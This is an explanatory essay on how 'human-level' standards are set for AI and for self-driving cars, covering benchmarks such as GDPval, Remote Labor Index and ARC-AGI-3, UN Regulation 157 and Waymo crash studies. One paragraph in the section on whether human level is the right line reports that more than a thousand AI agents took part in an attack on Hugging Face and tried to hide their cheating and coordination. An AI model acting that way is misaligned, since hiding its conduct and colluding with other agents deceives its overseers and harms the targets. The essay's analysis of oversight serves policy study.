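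A score of 50% is below parity because ties count in the model's favor. If two equally good professionals tied a fifth of the time, each would win 40% of the comparisons and "win or tie" 60%. A clause that required a system to *outperform* professionals should therefore compare wins with losses. GPT-5.4 lost 17% of its comparisons, so it would have passed such a test unless about two-thirds or more were ties.

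The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete jobs that freelancers had carried out, including product designs, animations, architectural plans, computer games and data analysis. Each project included the client's brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's result as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%.

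Both tests use a paid professional's work as the standard, yet the same model did very differently on them.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Single tasks from desk-based occupations | Whole freelance projects, often visual or audio |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| GPT-5's success rate in 2025 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

Differences in the kind of work explain part of the gap. A language model is better suited to writing a report than to editing a video or building a three-dimensional object, and it may have no reliable way to view the result. The projects are also longer, and one bad component can make the whole delivery useless. If a model had an independent 40% chance of doing each of four parts acceptably, it would complete all four only 2.6% of the time.

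These scores describe models from 2025 and early 2026, so the low figures do not show what the newest agents can do. The tests will probably still disagree when newer models are scored, because they differ in what they count as a piece of work. Neither test could establish whether a system meets the charter's definition, because both leave out physical work and most of the dealings with clients and colleagues that fill a working day. Scores based on preferences between two documents also reflect little of how serious a model's mistakes are. A model that wins nine comparisons and invents a dangerous drug dose in the tenth scores 90%.

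Using GDPval to test for AGI under OpenAI's own contract would also have created a conflict of interest. OpenAI designed and owns GDPval, and while the revenue share depended on AGI, the company stood to gain money from a high score. An expert panel would at least have needed tasks that OpenAI had never seen.

### One model, two scores on the same day

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation tests a different human ability, learning to do something unfamiliar. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small games without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply this on harder levels. The Foundation tried the games on members of the public who had never seen them, and people were able to solve all of them.

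A system gets little credit for winning by trial and error. In the scoring rules published at the launch in March 2026, the human baseline for a level is the number of actions taken by the second most efficient first-time player. The formula is:

Level score = (human actions / AI actions)^2, up to a maximum of 100%

If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 scores 25% and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

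Under these rules, 100% is a much higher standard than an ordinary person's performance. Someone who finished every level but used 50% more actions than the baseline would score only 44%. Quite different systems can also get the same middling score. A system would score 62.7% if it finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it played perfectly on enough levels to earn 62.7% of the credit and failed the rest. The first system would probably be better than most people at these games, while the second would have large gaps in its abilities.

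On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that has features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it can draw on at each step (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Managing context well can matter a great deal in a long game, because a player that loses track of what it has learned has to spend more actions relearning it.

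The same model could therefore have either triggered or failed to trigger a contract that defined AGI as human-level performance on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the choice of harness. The standard harness is better for ranking models, and the Foundation treats its result as the like-for-like figure. The higher score is more relevant to an overseer who wants to know what people can do with the product, provided that users get the same context features. A clause would have to name the harness or, better, count the best result from any publicly available setup.

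OpenAI said Astra had saturated the benchmark. The Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and its caution is justified even if one accepts the 99.9%. People can solve these games, so a system that fails them lacks something people have. Passing them removes that evidence against calling the system general, but does not show that it can run a laboratory or manage a two-month project.

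### Attempts to make "human-level" exact

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single threshold with a scale. They rate how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do, so a chess program can be superhuman without being general. To reach a general level, a system must meet that level's performance standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

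| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The two bills set a lower threshold than Morris and colleagues, who reserve the term superintelligence for a general system at the top level of their scale. Under either bill, a system meets the human comparison if it matches human cognitive performance, and a court could reasonably read that as the Competent level or even the Emerging one.

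Percentiles near the top are still hard to prove, and no sample can establish that a system is better than everyone. If testers recruited 100 skilled people for a task, a model whose true level was only the 98th percentile would beat all 100 of them about 13% of the time (0.98^100). The testers would also have to recruit skilled people for every task in the range, and the result would depend on who counted as skilled, which was already difficult to decide for virologists alone.

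*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses an established psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and long-term memory. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and AGI means 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

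The profile of abilities is more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which a person needs to do in almost any job. A system with full marks on the other nine abilities and zero on this one would score 90% but might still be unable to learn its duties over its first month at work. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a high total can hide such a weakness.

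A contract could use their 100% as a fairly strict definition of AGI, since no strength can make up for a missing ability. That strictness would be dangerous in a safety law, because a system with poor memory or hearing could stay below 100% for years while becoming extremely good at hacking.

### Whether human level is the right line

That possibility is the main argument against using human level as a safety threshold. Harm usually requires particular skills, and an AI system may acquire those long before it has the rest of a person's abilities. It may also get the same result in a different way. Early chess programs that beat grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents did, but they examined vastly more moves. An AI's weakness in a skill that human attackers need is therefore reassuring only if the AI needs that skill too.

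Speed and numbers can make up for a lack of skill. Suppose an expert makes one attempt a day at breaking into a computer system and succeeds 80% of the time. An AI agent succeeds only 10% of the time, but its operator runs 1,000 copies that each make ten attempts a day. Together, the copies average 1,000 successful break-ins a day, compared with fewer than one for the expert.

Expert: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 successes a day

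AI agents: 1,000 × 10 × 0.1 = 1,000 successes a day

The agents are far below human level on each attempt, but together they achieve 1,250 times as much as the expert. The calculation assumes that there are enough targets, failures carry no penalty and the copies do not all fail on the same targets. Real defences would reduce the advantage, but they would have to reduce it more than 1,250-fold before the expert was the greater threat. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents were involved in an incident that ended in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination. A test comparing one agent with one person would not have measured what so many agents could do together.

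Defenders of the human-level line can reply that crossing it changes what people can do about AI. Once a system does a whole job as well as an employee and costs less, the employer can remove the employee, who might otherwise have noticed a problem, refused an order or reported it. Once a system is better than the people who review its work, their approval is also much weaker evidence that the work is right. SecureBio has already had this problem with its virology answer key.

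The reply is right about why human ability matters, but there is no one general level of AI performance at which employers replace people or human review stops being reliable. Employers replace people job by job and consider cost as well as quality. Review can remain reliable after a system overtakes its reviewers, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify step by step. Review can also fail much earlier because there is too much to check. If agents produce 2,000 reports a day and a reviewer can read 20 properly, 99% of the work goes unchecked, even if the reviewer is better than the agents at every part of it.

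An overseer could plant known errors in the agents' work and record what share the reviewers catch. A fall from 90% to 50% would be a good reason to slow the work down or check it another way, whether or not anyone considered the system AGI.

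## Automated driving: as safe as a careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act covers only driving, whereas the bills on superintelligence compare a system with people across a wide range of mental work. Police forces and insurers have counted the harm from driving for decades.

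### A standard without a definition

A self-driving vehicle needs authorisation before anyone can use it on British roads without a person monitoring it. The transport secretary must decide whether it can travel autonomously, safely and legally, and must have particular regard to the safety principles. The principles' second aim under the Act is that British roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them.

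The Act does not define a careful and competent driver. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation paper published in June, proposes ten draft principles that set the standard at a level of safety "equivalent" to that of such drivers, the lower of the two levels in the Act. The principles mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, responding to hazards early and adapting to the weather. The consultation closed on 9 September. The UK government aims to have the necessary secondary legislation by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

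The department considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Too few self-driving vehicles will operate in Britain in the next few years to produce statistically significant results. Human crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Crash figures also come too late to inform a vehicle's first authorisation.

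These are good reasons to test behaviour first. But the department also assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will have similar safety records. That assumption is fair for people, because an examiner can expect a learner who passes the driving test to stop at a flooded road even if the test didn't include one. A machine that passes the same test might still drive into the water.

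### Turning a driver into numbers

An older international rule, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), defines the careful driver much more precisely. It covers systems that drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. According to the United Nations, it has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties.

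Under the regulation, a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To determine which collisions are preventable, a regulator can simulate a competent and careful human driver in the same situation. The regulation offers two models of such a driver. When another car cuts in, the first model works as follows:

1. The simulated driver notices the other car once its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
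2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. If the cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding, the driver brakes, reaching full force (0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s²) in 0.6 seconds.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and a car doing 64 km/h cuts in ahead of it. The gap closes at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second.

| Stage | Time | Reduction in the gap |
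|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.40 s | 4.00 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 7.50 m |
| Reaching full braking | 0.60 s | 5.54 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.02 s | 3.93 m |
| Total | 2.77 s | 20.97 m |

The simulated driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when the other car begins to stray. If the gap is 25 metres, the collision is preventable and the automated system must avoid it. At 18 metres the simulated driver crashes, so the collision counts as unpreventable for a human driver. The system must still avoid it if it safely can, and under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that people could not.

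The regulation also has a fixed rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid the crash if the time to collision is longer than:

Closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s = 10 / 12 + 0.35 = 1.18 s

At 10 metres per second, that is a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule measures the gap later than the driver model does, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the other car takes 0.72 seconds to get from the driver model's measuring point to the rule's, a gap of 11.8 metres at the rule's point corresponds to about 19 metres at the driver model's. In this example, the fixed rule is slightly stricter than the simulated driver.

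The second model brakes gently while a risk is still developing and harder, at up to 6 m/s², when a crash is close.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded in the United States, in which a car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time. They reconstructed each event without the driver's braking and let each model take over. The first model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed three times. The second braked much earlier than the drivers, which the researchers considered overly careful.

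A regulator that relied on the first model would therefore have classed three collisions as unpreventable although ordinary drivers had avoided them. The test is somewhat biased against the models, because the sample includes only drivers who avoided a crash, and others might have crashed in the same situations. Even so, a driver who meets the legal standard of competent and careful should probably do at least as well as these volunteers.

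### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Under the rules, a system must match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited process for managing safety, support their claims with simulations and with trials on tracks and public roads, and monitor the vehicles after release.

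The human standard is less precise here than in Regulation 157. In May, Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the standard, using either a simulated reference driver or a set of behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). This flexibility is hard to avoid because nobody has a model of how a careful driver would act in every situation in a city, but it means two manufacturers could meet the same standard by comparing their vehicles with different hypothetical drivers.

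The rules were not yet binding in autumn 2026. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The new regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

### Crash rates on the road

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has published the most evidence on how driverless cars compare with people. Its peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January 2025, and divides crashes into eleven types. Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from the human crash rate. There were 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for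 cyclists and motorcyclists. Harvey (2025), in *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, also reports a 96% reduction in crashes at intersections.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, provides an independent check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people. The paper had not completed peer review when IIHS released it in July, and it relies on Waymo for the mileage.

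The human crash rate has to come from the same kind of driving as the automated one. By Waymo's own figures, people in San Francisco have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile as people in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues therefore used human crashes and mileage from the urban areas and years in which Waymo operated, and excluded motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

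Unreported crashes are a bigger problem. Companies had to report even slight contact to the federal government, while Americans fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. After the researchers removed duplicates and events that were not crashes on public roads, 372 reported crashes remained for Waymo's driverless cars, or 7.4 per million miles. The human rate from police records was 4.06, so a direct comparison would have made Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

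Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have reported it to the police. They kept 64 crashes, including 39 doubtful ones, and got a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Waymo's researchers have instead added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total or counted only severe crashes, which people usually report.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo compared with people (95% interval) |
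|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89% lower) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower (41% to 74% lower) |
| Hitting a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
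| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 76% lower (97% lower to 69% higher) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

Deciding which crashes a person would have reported is subjective, but errors in those decisions are unlikely to explain the overall result. Waymo would have had about 203 crashes at the human rate, so to account for the whole difference, the researchers would have had to wrongly discard 139 of the 308 crashes they left out. The mix of cities does not explain the result either, because weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the reduction only from 68% to about 67%.

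Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but this figure is based on two crashes.

The injury figures somewhat overstate Waymo's safety, because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may drive more on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe, but nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to check this.

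An analysis of insurance claims did not rely on police reports, though it also used data from Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims, according to the Department for Transport. Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in the places studied. They provide no evidence about other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage.

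### Why deaths are harder to compare

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. This is only limited reassurance, because deaths are rare per mile even when people drive.

Suppose human driving causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American average. If a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous, its chance of having no deaths over a given distance is:

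Chance of no deaths = e^(−1.09 × miles / 100 million)

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than people, the distance must be long enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

Miles needed = (ln 20 / 1.09) × 100 million = about 275 million

A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, it would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that it is safer at all.

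The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At the study's rate, people would have had about 1.1 such crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

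Researchers can use injuries instead of deaths, since injuries are far more common. This works if a system reduces both in about the same proportion, but it may not. A system could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions but have a rare fault that makes it fail to respond to a pedestrian at high speed. Developers also keep changing the software, so some of the miles in any large total were driven by versions no longer in use.

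### Which driver?

The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which reviewed the law before the Act, suggested three possible standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to their consultation agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer.

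The average is the easiest to measure, but it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such people drive 10% of all miles and crash five times as often per mile as everyone else:

Average rate = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 5) = 1.4 times the rate of careful drivers

A vehicle 20% safer than the average driver would then crash 12% more often than a careful one. Streetsblog USA makes this objection in the headline of *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Teoh and colleagues also warn that crashing less often than people do does not by itself make a vehicle "safe", though they defend the average as a description of how people actually drive.

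Waymo's margin is large enough that it might meet the stricter standard too. On the same assumptions, careful drivers would have a rate of 2.9 per million miles, more than twice Waymo's. Their actual rate is unknown, because mileage records do not show who was sober and attentive. According to the Department for Transport, human error contributed to 88% of recorded British collisions in 2020, but careful drivers would not avoid all of these, since they make mistakes too.

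A standard based on the best drivers would be even harder to measure. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, the average person has one police-reported crash every 246,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 20 years to drive that far, so a clean record is weak evidence that a driver is excellent rather than lucky. The Dutch vehicle authority has suggested a more practical standard for lane-keeping systems, defining a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This identifies a real group of people, although examiners would judge how they drive rather than how often they crash.

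The department rejected a standard above "careful and competent" because nobody has defined one, and because stricter British rules could delay vehicles that would prevent crashes. The argument about delay is strong if automated vehicles replace average human drivers, but weaker if robotaxis mainly replace professional drivers or public transport, which may already be safer.

### Better on average, worse in particular situations

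A low overall crash rate can hide a serious weakness. In the IIHS data, cyclists are involved in only about 1% of human drivers' crashes. A system with three times as many of those crashes as human drivers, and half as many of all the others, would still have about 47% fewer crashes overall.

The draft British principles partly address this, because under them a vehicle should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The wording seems to allow some increase, and any increase would be hard to detect. Waymo's three crashes with cyclists are compatible with a crash rate well below the human rate, or with one more than three times the human rate. Waymo's own study, which used somewhat more mileage and a different measure, found a large reduction in injuries to cyclists, so the IIHS figure is not good evidence of a problem. It does show that even 50 million miles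 can be too few to estimate the rate of one kind of crash precisely.

Driverless cars may also fail in situations that most people handle easily. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars could not cope with floods. A company can keep its cars off the road in bad weather, and the British principles would require vehicles to operate only within their designed limits, but the company has to know about the weakness first. An undiscovered fault could also affect many more vehicles than one person's bad habit does, because thousands of cars in a fleet may run the same software.

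Regulators therefore need to investigate individual crashes as well as average rates. In 2023, a driverless car from Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless operations that October. The crash might barely have changed an average crash rate, but it revealed a failure that an attentive driver would probably have avoided.

### Why this comparison works better than most

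Driving is a single task, and a regulator can specify where and when a vehicle does it. A general-purpose model may do tasks as different as writing software and answering questions about viruses, so no single human rate applies to all its work.

The crash studies also measure harm directly, whereas a virology benchmark measures only knowledge. Someone must then estimate how much that knowledge would help an attacker. Teoh and colleagues could draw their human baseline from hundreds of thousands of crashes in ordinary traffic, while researchers who compare AI with virologists or doctors usually have to recruit a small group and give them artificial tasks.

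Finally, researchers can use mileage to turn incident counts into rates. An AI company may know how many harmful incidents people have reported, but chatbots have no equivalent of a mile, because a million conversations about cooking and a million about chemistry expose the public to very different risks.

Total harm depends on the number of miles driven as well as the crash rate per mile. If robotaxis drove half their miles empty, Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles would become 2.56 per million miles with a passenger, only 37% below the human rate. Cheap rides could also put more cars on the road. The Act's second aim covers this possibility by requiring British roads as a whole to become safer, however well each vehicle compares with a careful driver.
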